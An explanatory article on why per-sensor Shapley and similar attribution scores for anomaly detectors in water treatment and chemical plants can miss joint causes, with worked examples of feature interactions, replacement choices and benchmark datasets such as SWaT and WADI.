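# Feature interactions in explanations of cyber-physical systems: why one score per sensor can miss a joint cause

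## What does an alarm explanation in an industrial plant look like?

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that computers run through sensors and actuators, such as a water treatment plant, a power grid or a chemical works. Machine-learning detectors can monitor the system's readings and raise an alarm when they look wrong. An operator can see from the alarm when this happened but not where to look, so researchers add an explanation, usually a list of features with one score each. A feature is one input to the model, here the reading of one sensor or the state of one actuator. Some alarms, however, occur only because two or more devices are in certain states at the same time. An interaction is the part of a group's joint effect that the effects of its smaller subgroups do not account for, and a list of single scores has no entry for it.

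### A tank, a level sensor and a pump

A sensor turns a physical quantity such as a water level into a number, and an actuator turns a signal into a physical action such as starting a pump. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, reads the sensors and sets the actuators by fixed rules. A supervisory system called SCADA lets staff watch and override the controllers, and a database called the historian stores the readings.

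In the first stage of SWaT, a small working water treatment plant in Singapore, a motorised valve lets raw water into a tank, a level sensor reports how full the tank is, and a pump sends the water on to the next stage. Lin, Verwer and colleagues (2020), in *Using Datasets from Industrial Control Systems for Cyber Security Research and Education*, fitted a model to the recorded levels and recovered the cycle: the level rises slowly, then quickly, holds, falls quickly and starts to rise again. They also learned how the level depends on the valve and the pump. With both closed, their model gave a rapid fall a probability of zero. This dependence is an example of physical coupling, a link in the plant or its control logic through which one device's state affects another's. Because of this coupling, the same falling level can be routine or alarming, depending on the state of the valve and the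 pump.

Because the plant's components are coupled, one false reading can also make other components behave unusually. In the plant's third stage, a high level reading makes the controller run a pump that empties the tank. In *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) report a test in which they replaced that reading with a false 1,100 mm for seven minutes. The controller ran the pump while the actual water level fell below the low mark. Only the level reading was false, but the pump also departed from its usual pattern because it followed the control rules.

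### Three test systems

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) belongs to iTrust, a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD). Its six stages take in raw water, dose it with chemicals, filter it through fine membranes, remove chlorine with ultraviolet light, push it through reverse osmosis and store the result. Starting in December 2015, the plant's data historian logged 51 signals once a second for eleven days, seven of normal running and four with attacks. Goh and colleagues launched 36 attacks: 26 on one device, four on several devices within one stage, four on several devices across stages, and two that they class as single-point but multi-stage. By this count, at most ten attacks involve more than one device, which is few for studying joint causes (two or more device states that together produce an event they would not produce, or not to the same extent, separately).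 The split is also unclear, because they describe one single-point attack as shutting off a pump and holding the level reading at 700 mm to overflow the first tank, which would involve two devices.

For each attack, the team logged the start and end times, the devices attacked, the substituted value and the intended effect, then marked the rows between the two times by hand. Anyone testing a diagnosis can check it against the logged device names. The time labels are less reliable because they cover the manipulation but not its aftermath. After the twelve-minute overflow test, the plant took nearly two hours to settle, so rows recorded while it was still disturbed are labelled "normal". No attack occurs twice, and *SoK* (2023), a review of evaluations in industrial intrusion detection, calls SWaT "nearly useless" for measuring how well a detector finds one specific class of attack. Most of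 the attacks were also unconcealed. Kravchik and Shabtai note in *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) that when an attack switched an actuator, the attackers usually did not hide the resulting change in the plant.

WADI (Water Distribution) is the sister plant of SWaT and can take its water from it. SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* describes a three-stage plant with two raw water tanks, two elevated reservoirs, six consumer tanks and a return tank. The recording covers 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks in total. *DAICS* (2020), a paper on a deep-learning detector, divides WADI's 123 signals into 69 sensor readings and 54 actuator states, and reports that the attacks lasted two to 30 minutes. The first release had no label column. The attack times were listed in a separate document, and some were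 wrong. In December 2019 SUTD published a version that added labels to the file, corrected dates in the attack table and removed readings from unstable periods.

The third system, the Tennessee Eastman process, is a simulation. Downs and Vogel (1993), in *A plant-wide industrial process control problem*, modelled a chemical plant with a reactor, a separator and a recycle loop, in which gases react to form two liquid products. The model has 41 measurements and 12 valves to manipulate. Users switch on numbered faults at a chosen time, so the onset is known exactly. Ozgunay, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues (2026), in *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis*, ran 20 of these faults, each starting after eight hours of normal operation, and sampled the plant every three minutes. Fault 1, for example, changes the ratio of two gases in a feed stream. The labels for these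 faults refer to process disturbances, which need not correspond to any single column of the data. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, instead overwrote one chosen sensor or actuator in each run of a simulator of the same process, so the label is again the name of a device.

Later papers give different sizes for these datasets, often because they count different things. Fung and colleagues count every manipulated device separately. Alikhani (2026) explains in *DKD-KAN* that the original WADI file has 130 columns, but three of them hold an index, a date and a time, and four are empty. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) covers 14 WADI events but has root-cause labels for only 12. The SWaT total is harder to reconcile, since SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* gives 41 attacks and the dataset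 paper gives 36. The lower figure is better documented, since Goh and colleagues break it down by type, and Lin and colleagues, two of whom list iTrust as an affiliation, also use it. The dataset paper's device list wrongly classes the level sensor LIT-401 as an actuator, so a reader who counts the entries gets 24 sensors and 27 actuators instead of the actual 25 and 26.

| System | Count by its makers | Counts in later work |
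|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 51 signals, 36 attacks (Goh and colleagues) | 41 attacks (SUTD); 32 attacks with 43 manipulations (Fung and colleagues) |
| WADI | 123 signals, 15 attacks (SUTD) | 15 attacks with 24 manipulations (Fung and colleagues) |
| Tennessee Eastman | 41 measurements, 12 valves (Downs and Vogel) | 33 signals, 20 faults (Ozgunay and colleagues); 89 manipulations (Fung and colleagues) |

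### From forecast to alarm

Attack data are rare, and one attack tells little about the next. Most deep-learning detectors for plants therefore learn from normal data alone, by forecasting. The detector takes a window of recent plant states, 50 time steps in the work of Fung and colleagues, and predicts the next value of every sensor and actuator. When the next state arrives, the detector subtracts. For device $j$ with observed value $x_j$ and forecast $\hat{x}_j$, the prediction error is

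$$s_j = (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2$$

and the average of $s_j$ over all devices is the mean squared error of that moment. If it exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

Fung and colleagues set the threshold at the 99.95th percentile of the errors on normal data held back from training, so about one normal reading in 2,000 lies above it. At one reading a second, this gives about 43 seconds of false alarms a day, even if later normal operation matches the held-back data.

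Averaging errors across all signals can keep a single false reading below the alarm threshold until other devices react to it. Suppose every signal is measured in units of its own standard deviation, and one SWaT sensor is three units away from its forecast while the other 50 match theirs exactly. The mean squared error is then 9/51, or about 0.18. In WADI, which has 123 signals, the same deviation gives 0.07. In one SWaT attack on a conductivity sensor, a detector from Fung and colleagues raised its alarm more than 100 seconds after the manipulation began, once the rest of the plant had started to respond.

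Other designs avoid the average. Ozgunay and colleagues give each sensor its own threshold and call a moment anomalous when enough sensors cross their thresholds at once. They require two sensors in the Tennessee Eastman process and 15 in SWaT, where they expect an attack to disturb several stages.

### From alarm to scores

An operator can already get a crude explanation by sorting the devices by $s_j$ and starting with the largest error. But a large error shows only that a device departed from its forecast, and the pump in the tank example does so without being faulty. An attribution instead measures how much a feature, or a group of features, contributed to the model's output.

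Most attribution methods aim for an additive explanation, which expresses the model's output as a baseline plus one score per feature. To find the scores, a method needs to remove features from the model, but a detector built for 51 inputs will not run on 50. The usual solution is to keep a set of features, the coalition $S$, at their observed values and replace the others with reference values. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's resulting output, or its average.

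An explanation depends heavily on its reference values. Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe three common choices in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*: using a single fixed reference, such as the average normal reading; averaging the output over many reference values drawn from data; or averaging it only over states that are likely given the readings in the coalition. The first two are easy to compute but can create states that the plant never enters, such as a pump running at full flow into a closed valve. The third avoids this but requires estimating how all the readings depend on one another. The second and third agree in general only if the features are independent, which they are not in a plant full of control loops.

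Given a value function, the Shapley value is the best-known rule for the scores. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. Add the features one at a time, in some order, and note how much $v$ changes when feature $i$ joins. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. With $N$ for the set of all $d$ features,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

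The bracket is the change when $i$ joins coalition $S$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes anything gets zero, and a feature's score in the sum of two games is the sum of its scores in each.

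Suppose a detector uses a level reading L and a pump state P, and let $v$ be its prediction error. In this invented example, $v$ is 1 when both features are at their reference values, 3 when only L is at its observed value, 2 when only P is, and 8 when both are. L adds 3 − 1 = 2 if it switches to its observed value first and 8 − 2 = 6 if it switches second, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. P adds 1 or 5, so its value is 3. The two values sum to 7, the full rise from 1 to 8. The scores 4 and 3 don't show that more than half of this rise occurs only when both features are at their observed values.

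Even in a simple model, the scores depend on the reference. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a reference of (0, 0), each input scores one half. With a reference of (1, 0), the first input scores 0 and the second scores 1, because only the second differs from the reference. Both results are correct, so an operator who reads "pump: 0" needs to know whether the pump was already running in the reference.

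### LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and saliency maps

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, needs only the ability to run the model. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear model to these pairs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. They approximate the model's behaviour near that input, and are accurate only to the extent that this behaviour is linear.

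SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee (2017), uses Shapley values as the scores. The exact formula calls for every coalition, which for SWaT's 51 signals means more than two quadrillion. The general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, therefore samples coalitions and fits an additive explanation to their values by weighted regression. A coalition of size $s$ gets the weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the fit must match those two exactly. Among the rest, coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full count the most. With 51 signals, the coalitions of size 1 have a combined weight of 1, and those of size 25 have a combined weight of about 0.08. The regression returns the exact Shapley values if it uses every coalition, and an estimate if it uses a sample.

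LEMNA is a 2018 method designed for security applications. Like LIME, it fits a simple model to altered copies of the input, but its model is a mixture of linear regressions, which can fit a curve more closely than a single line can. A penalty called the fused lasso pulls the coefficients of neighbouring inputs towards each other. This suits sequential data, where one second's reading resembles the next. The coefficients again serve as scores.

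A saliency map requires access to the inside of the model because it uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. Fung and colleagues multiply the gradient by the input. One backward pass through the network gives the scores for all devices, without sampling. The scores need not add up to the output, so a saliency map is not strictly an additive explanation, though an operator would read it the same way. Related methods average the gradient over noisy copies of the input or along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

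LIME, SHAP and LEMNA expect a model with a single output, but a forecasting detector has one output per device. Fung and colleagues therefore follow earlier work and explain only the output of the device with the largest prediction error. For the saliency map, they use the mean squared error over all devices. A SHAP list and a saliency list for the same alarm thus explain different quantities, which matters when they disagree. Both lists give one score per device. Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, object that LIME, SHAP and LEMNA score mainly single devices, even when the plant links those devices tightly.

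### On the operator's screen

Fung and colleagues showed seven people who work with industrial control systems a mock-up of such an alarm for SWaT. It listed the ten highest-scoring devices out of 34 (an earlier version of their setup used fewer signals). These are the top five, with the device descriptions of Goh and colleagues added:

| Device | What it is | Current value | Anomaly score | Alert level |
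|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPIT301 | Differential pressure sensor that controls membrane cleaning | 19.59 | 10.11 | HIGH |
| MV302 | Valve from the filter to the dechlorination unit | 2.00 | 8.74 | HIGH |
| P302 | Pump that feeds the filter | 2.00 | 2.03 | HIGH |
| FIT201 | Flow sensor that controls chemical dosing | 2.44 | 0.54 | MEDIUM |
| P203 | Acid dosing pump | 2.00 | 0.54 | MEDIUM |

For an actuator, a value of 2 means open or running. The scores drop steeply after the third row, to between 0.45 and 0.53 for the remaining five devices. Participants described an alarm as the start of a manual investigation. Some said they would use the scores to choose the next tests and to consult their runbooks, the written procedures for known problems. Others would combine the scores with the control system's logs.

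An operator who knows the plant will see that the top three devices all belong to the filtration stage. The pump drives water through the filter, the valve lets it out, and the pressure sensor registers the filter's resistance. The screen has no column showing whether these are three separate disturbances or a single one that requires a particular combination of pump, valve and pressure.

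## What is a feature interaction, and how does it differ from correlation?

An interaction supplies the entry that a list of single scores lacks. For two features $i$ and $j$, with every other feature at its reference value, the pairwise interaction is

$$v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

The last term adds the baseline back once, because subtracting both single-feature values removes it twice. In the invented detector with a level reading L and a pump state P, the error rose from 1 to 3 with L, to 2 with P, and to 8 with both, so the interaction is 8 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 4. L alone accounts for 2 of the rise from 1 to 8, P alone for 1, and the combination for the other 4. The interaction is also the difference between the 5 that P adds to the error with L and the 1 it adds without L.

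### Positive, negative and zero values

In *shapiq*, a paper on a software package for computing interactions, Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) call a positive interaction value "synergy", a negative value "redundancy" and a value of zero "additive independence". Zero means only that the two features' effects add up, and both features may still matter a great deal.

A negative interaction value can arise when two features duplicate each other or when one switches off the other's effect, so "redundancy" is too narrow a name for it. Suppose a detector outputs 1 if either of two level sensors reads high, and both do. If a missing sensor is equally likely to be high or low, independently of the other, then $v$ is 3/4 with neither sensor known and 1 with one or both known. The interaction is therefore 1 − 1 − 1 + 3/4 = −1/4. Another detector outputs 1 only if a pump is running and a valve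 is closed. The pump is running, but the valve is open, which switches off the pump's effect. By the same averaging, $v$ is 1/4 with neither known, 1/2 with only the pump known, 0 with only the valve known and 0 with both known, so the interaction is again −1/4. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, tested whether interaction values alone could separate duplication from this kind of switching off, and found an accuracy of zero.

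Whether two features interact, and how strongly, also depends on the scale of the output, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out for medical studies. If the joint error in the level-and-pump example were 6 instead of 8, the interaction would be 2 when measured by differences. Measured by ratios, there would be no interaction, because L would triple the baseline error, P would double it, and the two together would multiply it by six.

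The scale of the output matters for plant detectors because they square their errors. Suppose the observed level moves a forecast 1 unit away from the true state, the observed pump state moves it 2 units, and the two shifts add up to 3. The raw errors of 0, 1, 2 and 3 have no interaction, but their squares, 0, 1, 4 and 9, have an interaction of 4. An explanation of the squared error would therefore show a joint effect that comes entirely from the squaring.

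### More than two features

The general form is the discrete derivative. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, write it, in slightly different notation, as

$$\Delta_S(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|R|}\, v(T \cup R)$$

$S$ is the group of interest, and $T$ is the context, a set of other features that already have their observed values. The sum runs over every subgroup $R$ of $S$, with a plus sign for the whole group, a minus sign for subgroups one feature smaller, and so on. With two features and an empty context, this is the pairwise formula above. With three, it is

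$$v(\{i,j,k\}) - v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i,k\}) - v(\{j,k\}) + v(\{i\}) + v(\{j\}) + v(\{k\}) - v(\emptyset)$$

If the invented detector also receives a flow reading F, its error might be 4 with only F observed, 6 with F and L, 5 with F and P, and 8 with all three. With F observed, the interaction between L and P is 8 − 6 − 5 + 4 = 1, compared with 4 without it. The three-way interaction is the difference, 1 − 4 = −3. In this example, most of the joint effect of level and pump disappears when the detector has the flow reading.

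When the context is empty, the derivative is also called the Möbius transform or Harsanyi dividend. Its values for all subgroups of a coalition, including the empty one, sum to the coalition's $v$. A pair's interaction can change with the context, and each pair of SWaT's 51 signals has about 560 trillion contexts. Each interaction index averages over these contexts with its own weights.

### Dependence, interaction and coupling

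Two readings are statistically dependent if knowing one changes what the other is likely to be. Correlation measures linear dependence. Dependence is a property of the data, physical coupling is a property of the plant, and an interaction is a property of the model's function together with the rule for replacing missing readings.

Papers on plants often treat interactions in a model and interactions in the plant as the same thing. Avdalović and colleagues note that sensors and actuators in water systems are "tightly interconnected". They fit a model with a product term for each pair of devices to a detector's output, and conclude that the fitted weights reveal "the underlying dynamics of asset pairs". But those weights describe how the detector responds to the two inputs, which may differ from how the devices affect each other. *HFN* (2022), a paper on another SWaT detector, uses "interaction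 among these variables" to refer to links in the treatment plant itself.

Simple cases show that none of the three implies another. For the interaction column, we assume that missing readings are drawn from the whole dataset, regardless of the values of the readings kept.

| Invented case | Dependence in the data | Interaction in the model | Coupling in the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two gauges on one tank; the model adds their readings | Yes | No | No |
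| Strength of a chemical stock and its flow rate, which staff set independently; the model multiplies them to get the dose | No | Yes | No |
| Inflow and level of a tank; the model forecasts the next level as the current level plus the inflow | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pipe pressure and a relief valve that never opened during the recording | No | No | Yes |

The gauges agree because they measure the same water, and neither affects the other. For the chemical dose, suppose the average strength is 2 and the average flow is 3, while the current values are 4 and 5. Then $v$ is 6 with neither value known, 12 with only the strength known, 10 with only the flow known and 20 with both known. The interaction is 20 − 12 − 10 + 6 = 4, which is the product of the two deviations from average. The relief valve's column in the data is constant, so it cannot correlate with anything, and a detector cannot learn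 from it how the valve affects pressure.

### What replaces a removed sensor

Marginal replacement is the name for averaging over reference values from the data at large, and conditional replacement for averaging only over states that are likely given the coalition's readings. With $f$ for the model, $x_S$ for the observed values in the coalition and $X_{\bar S}$ for the random values of the remaining features, the two value functions are

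$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The impossible states that marginal replacement can create also affect interactions. For example, a valve may be open half the time, with water flowing only then. If a coalition contains only a high flow reading, marginal replacement pairs that reading with a closed valve in half of the inputs. The detector's training data contains no such state, so its output there is an extrapolation. The resulting interaction correctly describes the detector's function, but partly in states that the plant cannot reach.

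Conditional replacement avoids those states but can create an interaction in a model that only adds its inputs. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, show this for two normally distributed inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Suppose the inputs are readings from the two gauges on one tank, their correlation is 0.8, and both gauges read 1. If only one reading is known, the expected value of the other is 0.8, so the expected sum is 1.8.

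| Replacement | Neither gauge | Gauge 1 | Gauge 2 | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2 | −1.6 |

Under conditional replacement, the interaction is generally $-\rho(x_1 + x_2)$, so two perfectly correlated gauges that both read 1 would have an interaction of −2. The model is still a plain sum, and the negative value reflects the overlap in the information the gauges give about the tank. If the gauges disagree, with readings of 1 and −1, the interaction is zero, even though this is the case that should worry an engineer.

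Bordt and von Luxburg prove that a purely additive model has no interactions under marginal replacement, no matter how strongly its inputs depend on one another. Under conditional replacement, this is guaranteed only if the inputs are independent. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) makes a similar distinction about the part of a model's behaviour that Shapley values fail to capture. This part comes from interactions in the model under marginal replacement, and from dependence between features under conditional replacement.

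Dependence can also hide a real interaction. In *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) define $v$ as the share of an outcome's variance that a set of features can predict, using conditional replacement. In one of their examples, the outcome is the sum of two independent inputs. In another, the inputs have a correlation of 0.5, and the outcome is their sum plus $\sqrt{6}$ times their product. In both cases, each input alone predicts half of the variance and the two together predict all of it, so the pairwise formula gives zero. In the second case, this is because the positive effect of the product exactly offsets the overlap between the inputs. No calculation from these values alone can distinguish the two cases. König and colleagues distinguish them by fitting the best model without an interaction and examining what it leaves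 unexplained.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers disagree about which replacement is right. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for marginal replacement. It treats an algorithm's inputs as the causes of its output, so removing an input should mean intervening on it while leaving the others alone. The calculation then doesn't require knowing how the devices behind the inputs affect one another.

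They support this with a model that outputs $x_1$ and does not use $x_2$, on data where the two are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, conditional replacement gives the unused input a Shapley value of 1/4, and marginal replacement gives it 0. The conditional values also imply an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/2 between the two inputs, although the model uses only one of them. An engineer who replaced the second sensor on this basis would not change the detector's output.

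The usual objection to marginal replacement is that it tests the model on impossible inputs. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of teenage grandmothers. It argues that such inputs matter little if the aim is only to map the model's decision boundary, but can mislead anyone who wants to explain the system behind the data. König and colleagues want to learn about the data rather than a particular model, so they avoid marginal replacement.

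*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the application, and tests one case for each. In the first, the researchers trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking credited features that the model did not use.

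For the other case, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Here the conditional ranking found more of those 40 genes, because the fitted model used a few genes from each correlated group and conditional replacement spread the credit to the rest. They also tried a model that itself spreads weight over correlated genes, which suggests that choosing such a model can provide some of the benefit of conditional replacement.

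Despite the gene result, conditional replacement is not a method for finding causes. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) considers a linear model with two correlated features and three possible reasons for the correlation: one feature causes the other, a common cause drives both, or the two influence each other. The ordinary conditional Shapley values are the same in all three cases. A plant's engineers need to know which case applies, because repairing one device helps the other only if there is an influence between them.

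Janzing and colleagues have the better argument when an operator asks why the detector raised an alarm, because that question is about the detector. Conditional replacement may also be impractical during an attack, because it needs normal data that resemble the readings in the coalition, and a manipulated plant may show combinations that normal data do not contain. Neither kind of replacement shows what happened in the plant, which is the operator's next question.

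### When a model interaction is evidence of a joint cause

Epidemiologists have a strict definition of a joint cause. VanderWeele and Richardson (2012), in *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures*, require at least one case in which the event happens when both causes are present but, with all other causes held fixed, would not happen if only the first or only the second were present.

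Their test uses the probability of the event in different states. Let $p_{11}$ be the probability of a tank overflow when the inlet valve is stuck open and the outlet pump is off, $p_{10}$ the probability with only the valve stuck, $p_{01}$ with only the pump off, and $p_{00}$ with neither. If nothing else influences both the device states and the overflow, or the analysis adjusts for whatever does, then

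$$p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} > 0$$

proves that a joint cause exists. If every overflow in the joint state would also have happened with one of the two faults alone, $p_{11}$ could not exceed the sum of $p_{10}$ and $p_{01}$. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, the difference is 0.4, so in some cases the overflow needs both faults.

The pairwise interaction adds $p_{00}$ back, so it exceeds zero more easily. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* uses this four-term formula to measure whether two treatments interact. A positive result proves a joint cause only if neither factor ever has the opposite effect. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* states this assumption for protective treatments, which must never harm anyone. To see why it is necessary, suppose low flow occurs only when two pumps are both off. If 1 stands for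 "running", the formula gives 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, although running both pumps does not cause low flow. Such tests must also use differences in probability because, according to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, no other effect measure has this logical link to causes that act together.

A model adds further conditions, because its output only estimates what the plant would do. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, prove when a change in a single input affects a model's output, on average, exactly if that input is a direct cause of the real outcome. The model must match the probabilities in the data exactly, those data must reflect the causal structure faithfully, no cause of the outcome may be missing, and no input may be a consequence of the outcome. An interaction between two inputs needs at least as much.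 It is evidence of a joint cause in the plant if:

- the output estimates the probability of a plant event, such as an overflow;
- the model is accurate for all four combinations of the two device states, which in practice requires data on each;
- no unrecorded factor distorts the link between the device states and the event;
- the inputs do not include consequences of the event;
- the interaction passes the three-term test, or the four-term test if neither state can ever prevent the event.

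Forecasting detectors of the kind used on SWaT don't meet several of these conditions. Their output is a prediction error, which measures how unusual a state is, not how likely an overflow is. They learn from normal operation, which may never include a stuck valve together with a stopped pump. Their inputs include devices that react to the event, like the pump that followed the false level reading in SWaT's third stage. Even without these problems, a model can learn the wrong pairs. When Oh trained models on data from known formulas, 91 to 95 per cent of the pairs ranked highest by established interaction indices were real.

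An interaction in such a detector is therefore a lead to follow up, because it identifies a combination of readings that the detector responded to. Engineers can check that combination against the control logic or, if they have a simulator, run all four combinations of the two states and count the events. A positive result from those runs proves only that the two states jointly cause some events of this type, not that they caused the present alarm.

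A missing interaction is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a running pump and an open valve together produce a flow that overfills a tank. If the detector also has a flow sensor, the pump and valve states add no information beyond the flow reading. VanderWeele and Richardson describe the general case: two variables can form a joint cause when considered as a pair, but not when the list of causes also includes the variable through which they act. A detector with enough sensors can therefore show no interaction between a pump and a valve that jointly flooded the tank.

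## What does one score per feature hide?

When two devices are involved in an alarm, each may add to the detector's output separately, both may be necessary, or either may be enough. The Shapley values can be the same in all three cases, even though an operator would have to act differently in each to end the alarm. One score per feature can therefore leave out information the operator may need. The arithmetic is not disputed, but it is unclear how often these cases arise in a plant and whether operators need to tell them apart.

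### Three alarms with the same scores

Suppose devices A and B together raise a detector's output from 0 to 1. In an additive alarm, each contributes 1/2 whatever the other does. In an AND alarm, the output is 1 only if both devices have their observed values. In an OR alarm, one device at its observed value is enough. Two simple ways to test a device are to insert it while the other stays at its reference value, or to remove it while the other keeps its observed value.

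| For either device | Additive | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of inserting it alone | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing it | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Interaction of the pair | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Two devices can be added in only two orders, so a device's Shapley value is the average of its insertion effect and its removal effect. The interaction is the difference between those two effects, so a Shapley value of 1/2 is compatible with an interaction of any size.

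An operator who reads "A: 1/2, B: 1/2" cannot tell what returning one device to its reference value will do. In the AND alarm, it brings the output back to 0. In the OR alarm, the output does not change until both devices are returned. In the additive alarm, the output falls by half, which may or may not take it below the threshold.

The same problem appears when someone uses the scores to predict the output for a smaller coalition. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that recommends four units of insulin and gives three test results scores of 1, 1 and 2. A doctor would expect a recommendation of 2 units without the third result, but the model might output 3. The paper proves that if the readable explanations are a narrower class of functions than the models, then for some model the explanation must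 either change from one coalition to another or give a wrong output for at least one coalition.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reproduces the model's output across coalitions. In the earlier example with a level reading L and a pump state P, the baseline was 1 and the scores were 4 and 3. Adding each score to the baseline predicts an error of 5 with only L observed and 4 with only P, but the detector outputs 3 and 2. Both predictions are too high by 2, half the interaction of 4. With two features, this gap is always half the interaction.

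Fumagalli and colleagues extend the comparison to any number of features. The effect of inserting a feature alone includes none of its interactions, its Shapley value includes an equal share of each interaction, and the effect of removing it includes each interaction in full. One of their test models is $2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$. With every input at 1 and every reference at 0, the output is 8.

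| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted alone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.33 | 8 |
| Removed | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the output. The insertion effects leave out the interactions, and the removal effects count each interaction once for every member. The three measures can also differ in sign for the same feature. Fumagalli and colleagues tested a model that rates film reviews on the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". Inserting "but" alone made the rating more negative, yet its Shapley value was positive because of its interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable".

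### The squared difference of two meters

Squaring an error can create an interaction, as in the earlier example of a shifted forecast, and this changes the scores even where the physical relation is linear. Take two flow meters on one pipe, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be their deviations from normal, with zero as the reference. The meters normally move together, so a detector can use $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ as its anomaly score. Multiplied out, this is $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 2x_1x_2$. The squares belong to one meter each, and $-2x_1x_2$ is the interaction. Each meter's Shapley value is its own square plus half the interaction:

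$$\phi_1 = x_1(x_1 - x_2), \qquad \phi_2 = x_2(x_2 - x_1)$$

Without the square, the output would be $x_1 - x_2$, with scores of $x_1$ and $-x_2$ and no interaction.

| Deviations | Anomaly score | Meter 1 alone | Meter 2 alone | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 and 0 |
| (3, −3) | 36 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 18 and 18 |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 9 | 9 | −18 | 0 and 0 |
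| (2, 4) | 4 | 4 | 16 | −16 | −4 and 8 |

When the deviations are 3 and −3, half of the anomaly score arises because the meters moved in opposite directions. Each meter gets a score of 18, as it would if it had contributed 18 on its own. When both meters rise by 3, there is no alarm and both meters' scores are zero, although either deviation alone would have produced an anomaly score of 9. When the deviations are 2 and 4, meter 1 gets a negative score because its deviation partly matches meter 2's and so reduces the disagreement.

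None of these numbers identifies the faulty meter. Deviations of 3 and 0 could mean that meter 1 reads too high. They could also mean that the flow really rose by 3 and meter 2 is stuck at its normal value, in which case the faulty meter gets a score of 0. The interaction is also 0, so reporting it would not help. A reading that equals its reference value always has a score of 0 and no interactions, however wrong it is. Deviations of 2 and 4 could mean that the flow rose by 2 and meter 2 reads too high, or that it rose by 4 and meter 1 reads too low.

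Common anomaly scores have the same structure. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, study the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of readings lies from the average while allowing for the correlations between them. Let $z_k$ be the deviation of reading $k$ from its mean, and let $\omega_{jk}$ be the entries of the inverse covariance matrix. They prove that, with the means as reference values,

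$$\phi_k = z_k \sum_j \omega_{jk} z_j, \qquad I_{jk} = 2\,\omega_{jk}\, z_j z_k$$

where $I_{jk}$ is the interaction of $j$ and $k$. All interactions of three or more readings are zero. For a score of this type, what a list of single scores leaves out is therefore entirely pairwise, and the formulas give it exactly without any sampling of coalitions.

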